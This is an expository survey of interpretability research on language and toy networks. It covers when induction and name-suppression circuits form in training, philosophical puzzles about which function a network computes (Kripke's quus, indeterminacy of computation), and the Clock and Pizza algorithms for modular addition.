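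These measurements show that an algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change. They don't show whether the circuit formed suddenly, because they began only after every type of head had appeared. The heads identified by ablation at one checkpoint may be the wrong ones for a later checkpoint of the same run, even if the description of the algorithm still holds.

The set of induction heads also changes during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined up to ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion on each token. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training in all three. Of the heads in either the first set or the final set, only about a third were in both, as when two sets of four heads have two in common. In OLMo the difference came entirely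 from heads that joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads stopped showing the induction pattern.

Xu then removed these former induction heads to test whether they still mattered. The ones that had become attention sinks no longer mattered. Two of OLMoE's strongest had instead begun attending to earlier copies of the current token, and removing one of them lowered accuracy on a repetition test by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that the intact model scored only 4–5%. A search for heads with the standard induction pattern would have missed this head. Xu had only one run of each model, so other seeds could produce a different mix of outcomes.

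### A missing part can make the model worse than chance

A model can do worse than chance at a task before the circuit for it is complete. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) compared the scores that Pythia models gave to the two names in indirect object identification. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model scored the correct name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. Nine other runs of that size, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below 50%.

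This happened because one mechanism developed before another. Certain heads were already copying the repeated name to the end of the sentence. Dahiya and Blondin confirmed this by altering the information those heads read at the name's first mention. When it carried a different name, the heads' contribution shifted to that name. The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at this point. It gave that name under 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000.

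They then copied this head's final weights into the early checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. They also neutralised the head in the finished model by replacing its output with an average.

| Pythia model | Accuracy at the lowest point | Same checkpoint with the head's final weights | Finished model with the head neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% | 69% | 78% |
| 410 million | 29% | 89% | 90% |
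| 1 billion | 36% | 81% | 99% |

The transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final models, measured by the average difference between the two names' scores. This result is some of the most direct evidence from language models that an ability can depend on one part that forms late in training, because the rest of the early network could already use the head. The last column fits less well with Dong's claim that a circuit missing one part has none of the ability. Other heads may have compensated, but the final models did not need this one to choose the right name most of the time.

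Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once other heads have made the repeated name a likely answer. That would be the same kind of dependence that Singh and colleagues found among the parts of an induction circuit.

Anyone who counted only top choices would miss the dip. At its lowest point, the 160-million model's top choice was neither name on 98.7% of prompts, so its score would have been close to zero before, during and after the dip, and improved only later. Baherwani and colleagues used this stricter criterion and saw an ability appear, but the attention patterns they reported show a trace of the earlier preference. Before the jump, the head they examined gave much of its attention to "John", and afterwards it gave most to "Mary".

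### Circuits that form gradually

Some circuits seem to develop gradually. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how models track the role a word plays in an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", a model should name a destination, such as "office". If "to the" becomes "with the", it should name an instrument, such as "truck". At every checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each connection contributed to the right answer and defined the circuit as the 200 connections that contributed most.

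In the fully trained Pythia 1B, about 90% of the estimated contribution passed through 20 heads and MLPs. The circuits' size and density changed smoothly during training, and Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits formed by continuous refinement. Their statistical evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They tried to locate a turning point in how concentrated each circuit was and got very wide ranges, such as steps 128 to 114,000 for expressions of time. A wide range can mean that there was no turning point, or that the measurements were too few or too noisy to find it. For instruments, the best estimate was step 50,000, which lies outside the estimated range of 128 to 10,000.

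The researchers also measured how much of the model's performance the circuit could reproduce alone, and this rose and fell sharply. For beneficiaries (the people for whom something is done), it peaked at step 50,000 and then dropped. They argue that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it, but the order is reversed in their own timings for instruments and times. So the smooth development they report is in the arrangement of connections, and it's unclear how that relates to the ability.

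They also compared circuits between models. Among the 30 most important parts, the overlap was 24% between Pythia 14M and 410M, 42% between Pythia 410M and 1B, and 51% between Pythia 1B and a Llama model of similar size. The overlap in connections was only 11–17%. They take this to mean that models reuse similar parts but connect them differently. An overlap of 51% means about 20 shared parts out of 30. If the comparison matches parts by layer and number, as it appears to, the 16 MLPs that both 1B models have could account for most of those matches. A match between heads would mean little, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

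*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* gives a clearer example of gradual assembly. It concerns a neuron that responds to German text and neurons in later layers that continue common German letter or word sequences only when the German neuron is active. Both parts formed early and independently, and each was useful on its own. The German neuron raised the probability of common German tokens, and the sequence neurons raised the probability of likely continuations. They gradually joined into a circuit only after both existed.

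The parts were finished before they connected, as the assembly hypothesis describes, but there was no sudden jump. Evidence that an ability is assembled from existing parts therefore need not support the claim that it appears suddenly, or vice versa.

### What a smooth loss curve can hide

The average loss is a poor guide to either. While Pythia 160M was getting worse at choosing between the two names, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue that sudden changes are common throughout training and that averaging hides them. Their method splits each change in loss into contributions from different directions in the weights, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. It can find a breakthrough even if nobody has named the ability beforehand,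 but someone still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common.

A LessWrong post on *stagewise development in neural networks* describes another way to find hidden stages, which it applies to small attention-only language models with 3 million parameters. It uses two measures that don't require testing for a particular ability. The first is the breadth of the region of low loss around the current weights, and the second tracks the main ways the model's outputs change over training.

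Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, instead tested named abilities, giving ten models from four families 91 tasks. Of these, 38 combined simpler tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The order in which models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). Copying emerged first, and multi-step reasoning emerged late. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both.

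An ability that appears before its supposed parts is hard to explain if abilities are assembled from simpler ones, unless the network divides the task differently from the researchers. The three strongest exceptions all involved giving a word's first letter, so a problem with that task may explain them. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when the researchers timed each task by when a model reached a fraction of its own best score, rather than a fixed accuracy.

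Abilities can emerge in a stable order even if their timing is random. Changing the random seed can shift one ability by thousands of training steps without much effect on its rank among 91 tasks spread over hundreds of billions of tokens. But Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so their data can show which ability emerged first much better than whether it emerged suddenly.

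### Why some studies find jumps and others do not

The spacing of checkpoints accounts for some of the disagreement. Induction heads typically form between 2 and 5 billion tokens into training. In Pythia, this is between about steps 950 and 2,400, a range with only two saved checkpoints. Xu describes a sharp transition in OLMo, where the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between adjacent checkpoints, but those checkpoints were 70,000 steps apart, so the transition may not have been sharp. The same share rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE.

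Averaging over prompts can make abrupt changes look like a gradual one that lasts for many checkpoints. Wide spacing between checkpoints can't do this, though it can exaggerate suddenness. Suppose a model learns to answer each of 100 prompts within a single 1,000-step interval, with the prompts spread evenly over 20,000 steps. Its average accuracy then rises in a straight line, by 5 percentage points per interval, even though its performance on every prompt jumped. Baherwani and colleagues saw such differences in timing between prompts, so they relied mainly on single prompts. This makes the jumps visible, but a jump on one copying prompt doesn't show that the model has learned to copy in general.

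Averaging cannot explain everything either, because Olsson and colleagues saw a jump even in an average over long stretches of ordinary text. The choice of task probably matters more in that case. Unlike the pieces of an induction circuit, the German neuron and the sequence neurons each lowered the loss on their own, so training could build them separately and then gradually strengthen the connection between them. If so, an ability should grow gradually when its parts are useful separately and appear suddenly otherwise.

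No one has yet compared the two kinds of ability under the same conditions. That would take checkpoints every few dozen steps, several seeds, and a separate score for each prompt. Dahiya and Blondin saved checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, which suggests that checkpoints this frequent are feasible, but they trained only one 160-million-parameter model and studied a single task.

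## Why correct answers do not settle which function is computed

The checkpoint studies dated an ability from when a model began to answer correctly. Correct sums are evidence that a model adds, but many other functions give the same answers on any limited set of tests. Philosophers have long studied a version of this problem, asking what makes it true that a person, a calculator or a brain cell is adding.

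### Addition and "quus"

The best-known example comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now calculates that 68+57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. In that case the answer should have been 5. All of the person's earlier sums fit both functions.

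The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts that Kripke grants the suggestion is "absolutely wild" but asks what fact about the person refutes it. Remembering a rule for addition doesn't refute it, because the words of the rule could have quus-like meanings too. Nor does a disposition to answer with the sum, because the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from addition only for numbers too large for the person ever to add.

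Kripke asks what someone means by "plus", whereas researchers who study networks ask only which function describes a network's outputs, including the ones nobody has checked. One reply to Kripke is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. He rejects it partly because people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their past answers. The reply is more useful for networks, because researchers have to infer a network's function and can reasonably start with the simplest one that fits.

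### Counting the functions that fit

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose a network gives the right sum for 9,000 of them and nobody has tested the other 1,000. The sums run from 0 to 198, so even if we allow only those 199 answers, the number of functions that fit every test is

199 × 199 × … × 199 = 199^1000,

which has 2,299 digits. Only one of these functions is addition.

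If the tester picked the 9,000 pairs at random, the practical problem is much smaller than this number makes it seem. A network that is wrong on one pair has a 10% chance of passing, and one that is wrong on three has a chance of about 0.1%. But tests often follow a pattern. Someone who tried every pair whose first number is below 90 would also have run 9,000 tests, but could not tell addition from a function that adds correctly on those pairs and gives 5 on all the others.

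For a range this small, researchers can remove the doubt by running the other 1,000 pairs. They can't do this for every range, since there are 10^40 pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. Even a complete test of one range doesn't show which function the network computes outside it.

Networks do depart from addition outside the range they were trained on. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned language models on additions of limited length and then tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, fine-tuned on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of such sums right. Its accuracy was 13.6% at 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% at 33 or 34. Addition is the simplest hypothesis that fits the model's answers to the shorter sums, but it would have predicted the answers to the longer ones badly.

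How far a network generalizes beyond its training data also depends on its design. A small Qwen model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits got no sums right at 23 or 24 digits. When Barman and colleagues gave it extra information about which digits line up in columns, but no procedure for carrying, it got 34% right. They accept that longer numbers also test whether a model can represent the digits at all. So these models don't compute addition for numbers of every length, but a model that fails could still be following the right method and executing it badly.

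### Mistakes depend on the intended function

Kripke's objection to a defence of calculating machines also applies to the claim that such a network adds but makes mistakes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) summarises the lecture in which he raised it. Every real machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so none gives the right product for every pair of numbers. A defender can answer that a machine would do so if it never malfunctioned. But a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and its physics does not include what it is supposed to do. Burgess concludes that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program that someone takes it to be running.

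Suppose a network answers 36+59 with 85. If it is supposed to do column addition, it has dropped a carry, but 85 is correct if it is supposed to add each column without carrying. The designers' intentions settle which function a pocket calculator is supposed to compute, and researchers' intentions partly settle it for a small network they trained on a list of sums. Intentions help less with a language model, because its developers trained it to predict text and may never have thought about addition.

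Errors are still useful evidence. If the network never carries, it should answer 48+57 with 95, and a researcher can check that prediction without deciding whether the network is doing addition badly or correctly computing a different function.

Another defence appeals to what the machine would do if it had more capacity. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compares this to a glass that would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though nobody can take it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass there, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to add unimaginably large numbers. His reply seems even stronger for a transformer, because a version with more layers would need more weights, and what it did would depend on how someone set them.

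Looking inside the network helps more. To compute the original quus, a network needs some mechanism that detects numbers of 57 or more and switches to answering 5. If researchers understand how the network adds and find no such mechanism, they have good reason to reject quus even for pairs they haven't tried. David Lewis made a related point about people, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different.

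However, a network can fail to add correctly even without a special switch. On a circle of period 1,000, neighbouring numbers are only 0.36 degrees apart, and a network that adds by rotation may be too imprecise to separate them. Researchers can use the mechanism to work out where to expect such failures, but not to determine which internal states represent which numbers. They must already assume such a mapping to perform an interchange intervention on the carry.

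### One device, two functions

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that the physical behaviour of a device often does not determine which function it computes. Their main example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, where 0.2 to 0.7 volts counts as low and 1.0 to 1.5 volts counts as high. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

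| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means true, the gate computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. If low means true, the same gate computes OR, which is true when at least one input is true. Testing more inputs can't settle which function it computes, because both readings fit the gate's output for every possible input.

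Some functions are not ambiguous in this way. A NOT gate still computes NOT after the labels are swapped. Swapping the labels also leaves 4 of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs unchanged, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs.

When a device has more than two states, the function it computes also depends on which states we choose to group together. Fresco and colleagues describe a device that distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. It outputs high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. The device computes OR if middle and high both count as true, and AND if only high does.

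Devices that work with numbers are ambiguous too. Suppose a box's output voltage is the sum of its input voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts give 5. The box adds if the voltages stand for numbers directly, but if they stand for base-10 logarithms, the same run multiplies 100 by 1,000 to give 100,000.

Correct answers in modular addition can also fit a second function. Suppose a network adds the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, and someone relabels them, in that order, as 1, 2, 4 and 3. Under the new labels, the network multiplies modulo 5. For instance, 1+2=3 becomes 2×4=3, because 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. All 16 pairs work this way, so a complete test of the network fits both descriptions.

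This is less of a problem for a language model's inputs and outputs than for its internal parts. People already use "36" and "95" as numerals, and the model learned from text that uses them that way. A direction in the residual stream has no such public meaning. In such cases, Fresco and colleagues recommend also looking at what surrounds the device. For a part of a transformer, this means tracing its connections to the tokens it reads and writes. These connections can matter because Llama also uses its base-10 addition to reason about months.

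### How much work the interpretation may do

If any choice of labels were allowed, almost anything could count as an adder. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins tries to say what limits the choice. A calculator's buttons and displays are physical things, while addition relates numbers. The calculator adds if there is a way to interpret button presses and displays as numbers so that entering two numbers causes it to display their sum. It would still add if someone mislabelled the buttons and scrambled the display, and a user could work out what stood for what.

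Cummins then asks why an adding machine isn't also a multiplying machine under some other interpretation. The machine displays 4 for both 2+2 and 1+3. To treat it as multiplying the same numbers, a user would have to read the first 4 as 4 (2×2) and the second as 3 (1×3). The display is the same in both cases, so the user would have to do the multiplication to know how to read it. An acceptable interpretation must leave the computation to the machine, and Cummins calls such an interpretation "direct".

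Cummins admits that he can't define directness. A user could consult an enormous lookup table instead of multiplying, and some legitimate interpretations take effort, such as converting the output of a base-3 adding machine. He also considers an interpretation on which a display of 5 stands for Richard Nixon and every other display stands for a number. Like quus, it treats one set of cases differently for no reason. He calls it "cooked up" but has no general rule that excludes it. His condition also doesn't clearly exclude the box that adds logarithms, since a slide rule works the same way and people readily say that it multiplies.

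Even without an exact definition, the condition is useful for judging probes, which interpret a network's activity. Barman and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on addition and probed it at the answer position. Their linear probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and that of the second 98% of the time, but it recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 10%. A more powerful probe could score much higher by storing the 100 sums of digit pairs and looking up the right one, but then the probe would be doing the addition.

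In a second version of the model, which had extra numerical inputs and training targets, the linear probe found the sum's last digit 84.8% of the time. Yet this version got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. A researcher who can read information directly from a network therefore still can't be sure how it will behave outside the tested range.

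### Learning speed as a test of the algorithm

Even when people agree on which function a model computes, correct answers do not show which algorithm it uses. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every intermediate state before the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it wrote every state correctly for only 24 of those.

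Researchers usually look for parts of a network that match an algorithm's steps. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) proposes instead that which algorithm a network implements depends on how quickly it learns other mappings. For example, 2*x*+2 and 2(*x*+1) always give the same answer, but the first doubles before adding and the second adds before doubling. They differ in how many of their numbers have to change to produce a new mapping.

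| Current algorithm | To compute 4*x*+2 | To compute 4*x*+4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*+2 | 4*x*+2, one change | 4*x*+4, two changes |
| 2(*x*+1) | 4(*x*+½), two changes | 4(*x*+1), one change |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4*x*+2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4*x*+4 faster. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) tested this on 100 small networks that had learned 2*x*+2 from different starting weights. They trained each network further on six such pairs of mappings and assigned it an algorithm if at least five pairs indicated the same one. By this test, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 did neither consistently.

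If each pair were a coin toss, about 22 networks would have qualified, but 67 did. That comparison probably overstates the evidence because the pairs differ only in their multiplier, so a network that favours one kind of mapping in the first pair may well favour it in the rest for the same reason.

Other methods hardly distinguished the two groups of networks. Linear probes found both 2*x* and *x*+1 perfectly in every layer, as expected when each is a simple function of the input. The networks' accuracy and patterns of activity did not separate the groups, and their weights separated them only weakly. Morrison and colleagues got similar results with image classifiers, where they used learning speed to distinguish networks that detect two shapes jointly from those that detect each separately.

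Evidence from learning speed can also conflict with evidence from a network's internal parts. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that doubles its input and then adds 2. Under ordinary training, it learned 4*x*+2 faster than 4*x*+4, as expected. When they used a training rule that also pulled the weights towards each other, the same network learned 4*x*+4 faster. By the learning-speed criterion, its algorithm had changed, even though its starting weights were the same. Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data.

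The criterion doesn't determine which labels to use, since anyone who times how quickly a network learns 4*x*+2 has already decided which numbers its inputs and outputs stand for. It also requires a list of candidate algorithms and a network that can still learn, and the extra training might need too much data for the largest language models. Its results are more useful for forecasting what a network will learn next than for predicting its present answers, because two networks with the same design and weights give the same answers whatever training is planned for them.

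## Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers can avoid some of the doubts about which function a network computes by training it on a small function and listing every answer themselves. A common choice is addition modulo *n*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by *n*. Modulo 12, for example, 8+9 is 5. Even for *n* = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs, so anyone can test a trained network on all of them. Researchers have still disagreed about which algorithm the networks use and which parts of them carry it out.

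### Adding by angles

Rotation suits modular addition because angles also wrap around. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270. These angles add up to 510 degrees, which is the same position as 150 degrees, where 5 is.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. Let *w* = 360° × *k*/*n*, where the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 wrap around the circle. The network then works in four steps:

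1. The embedding converts *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of the angles *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them, using the identities
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin *wc*.
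4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For 8+9 on the clock face, step 2 gives a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5, the values for an angle of 150 degrees. Step 3 then gives a score of 1 to the answer 5, 0.87 to its neighbours 4 and 6, and −1 to 11, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

The network needs several frequencies because a single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are 3.2 degrees apart, and the closest wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Changing the frequency reorders the numbers around the circle but leaves the gap the same. Adding the scores from several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies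 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

### The evidence for the algorithm

That network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was *a*, *b* and an equals sign, with each number as a single token. The researchers trained it with weight decay on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

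They found the expected waves at every stage. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much weight in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the map from neurons to output scores. The neurons' activity along these directions closely matched the cosines and sines of *w*(*a*+*b*) in step 2. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.

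Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activity of the 433 specialised neurons with values calculated from a formula raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This replacement showed, as ablation alone could not, that the formula captures what matters in those neurons on all input pairs.

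*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, uses the same algorithm as transformers. The paper also confirms, by changing the weights, that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

### Grokking and progress measures

The network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only around epoch 10,000, long after it had memorised its training examples. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm the trained network used, they could measure how much of that algorithm was present at each point in training.

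"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" defines two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies used by the fully trained network are kept in the output scores, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which don't depend on a few particular frequencies, and rises as the network comes to rely on the general method.

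| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general method developed over 8,000 epochs in which the test score barely changed. The score jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method on unseen pairs.

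*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) offers related evidence from MLP-only networks. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights (how far each wave is shifted along the number line) and built an idealised network from them. Networks trained on many wrong labels got only 0.40% of additions right, but idealised versions with the same phases got 95.8%, so the phases must already have been nearly correct. However, the researchers supplied the clean waves, so the result doesn't mean that the original networks contained a working adder masked by something else.

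Researchers can't calculate the progress measures until training has finished, because the measures depend on the frequencies the network ends up using. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come. Other tasks may also need different measures. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies tracked progress on modular addition, but modular multiplication required a different statistic.

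A smooth overall change can also hide abrupt changes in a network's components. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) applied the same measures to a network that learned to combine permutations. This network also moved smoothly from memorising to generalising, but it learned its two separate components suddenly, one at about epoch 250 and the other at about epoch 50,000.

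### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some learned the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others learned an algorithm it calls the Pizza, which also places the numbers on circles but computes the sum from them differently.

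The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the average of the points for 8 and 9 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 255 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 510 degrees, which is equivalent to 150, so the answer is again 5. The numbers 2 and 3 also sum to 5, and their average lies at 75 degrees, directly across the centre. The averages of all pairs that sum to 5 lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to the line for any other answer form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. The network has to determine which pair of slices contains the average.

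The two algorithms need different operations. The Clock multiplies a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and attention can do this. The Pizza only has to add them and take absolute values, because

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*,

which doubles the angle. Neurons that turn negative values into zero can produce absolute values easily, since one neuron can pass on the positive part of a number and another the negative part.

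But the Pizza can't handle numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do those for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness shows in the formula for the score:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 8+9 but only 0.26 for 11+6, where the points for the two numbers are 150 degrees apart. Using several frequencies helps here as well, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

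Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. For each network, they measured how much the score of the right answer varied among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, compared with how much it varied overall. A low ratio means that *a* − *b* largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. They also measured whether small changes to the embeddings of *a* and *b* affect the scores in the same way. In the Pizza they do, because the network uses only the average of the two embeddings.

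| Measure | Typical Pizza network | Typical Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Variation at equal difference, relative to total | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing *a* and *b* | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

The Pizza network in this table had constant attention, so it could not vary how much it attended to each position, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to be hybrids, possibly with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

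A formula's fit to a network's scores isn't enough to identify the algorithm the network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the Pizza formula, and vice versa. The more specific test of Zhong and colleagues did distinguish the two. The 2026 study trained networks with different learning rules, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the variation ratio, far from the range for Pizzas.

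Zhong and colleagues' main comparison of Clock and Pizza covered only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks for later work. A complicated curve can appear when waves of two different frequencies are plotted against each other, so some of these networks may still have used the same waves.

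### How neurons cancel each other's errors

A single neuron responds to many wrong answers as well as the right one. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a network of such neurons can still be reliable. They trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

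Suppose that a neuron's weights form a wave with phase *φ*. It then receives cos(*wa*+*φ*) + cos(*wb*+*φ*). If it squares this sum, as the neurons in He and colleagues' theory do, the result is

2 cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (1 + cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)+2*φ*)).

The sum *a*+*b* now appears with twice the original phase. He and colleagues found the same doubling in their trained network, where each neuron's output weights had twice the phase of its input weights. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so when the network adds up their outputs, every term that still contains *φ* cancels. What remains is proportional to

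cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The correct answer has the highest score, but as in the Pizza algorithm, the score depends on *a* − *b*. When all frequencies are present, this dependence also creates false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. He et al. therefore call the network's output a "flawed indicator" of the sum.

He and colleagues also explain why the seed matters. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. They prove that a frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and its input and output phases are already close to the doubled relation. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. The proof covers neurons that square their input, but the networks in the main experiments used the more common rule of setting negative values to zero.

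### A dispute over permutations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, and every element has an inverse, which undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. The order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use one algorithm for all such groups. Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In this algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the Clock is a special case.

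Their main evidence came from a small network trained on the 120 rearrangements. Two of the possible sets of matrices accounted for about 85% of the variation in its output scores. They could recover the entries of the product matrices from the neurons' activity. When they replaced that activity with the exact entries, the loss fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the network instead checks facts about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place *x*, and the second moves whatever is at some place *y* to place 5, so the combination moves object 1 to place 5 only if *x* = *y*. A neuron can test whether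 *x* = *y* by adding a number from each input. The first input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on *x*, and the second contributes the negative of the value for *y*, so the total is zero when the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they identify the rearrangement.

The rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset, a set of elements that share a property of this kind. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks and found that nearly all neurons responded to cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks.

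They also made changes whose effects their account predicts. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, since matching values still cancel. Replacing the neurons' usual rule with an absolute value lowered the loss, because the usual rule outputs zero for negative totals as well as for matches. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

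So two teams examined the same kind of network on the same task, each with experiments to support its explanation, and reached incompatible conclusions.

### Checking an explanation by proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue that each team had described part of a larger structure. They found that the neurons' weights come from small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the rearrangements of five objects, one such set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron built from these points shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Wu and colleagues also prove that if a neuron's weights on one input show both patterns, those weights must come from such a set.

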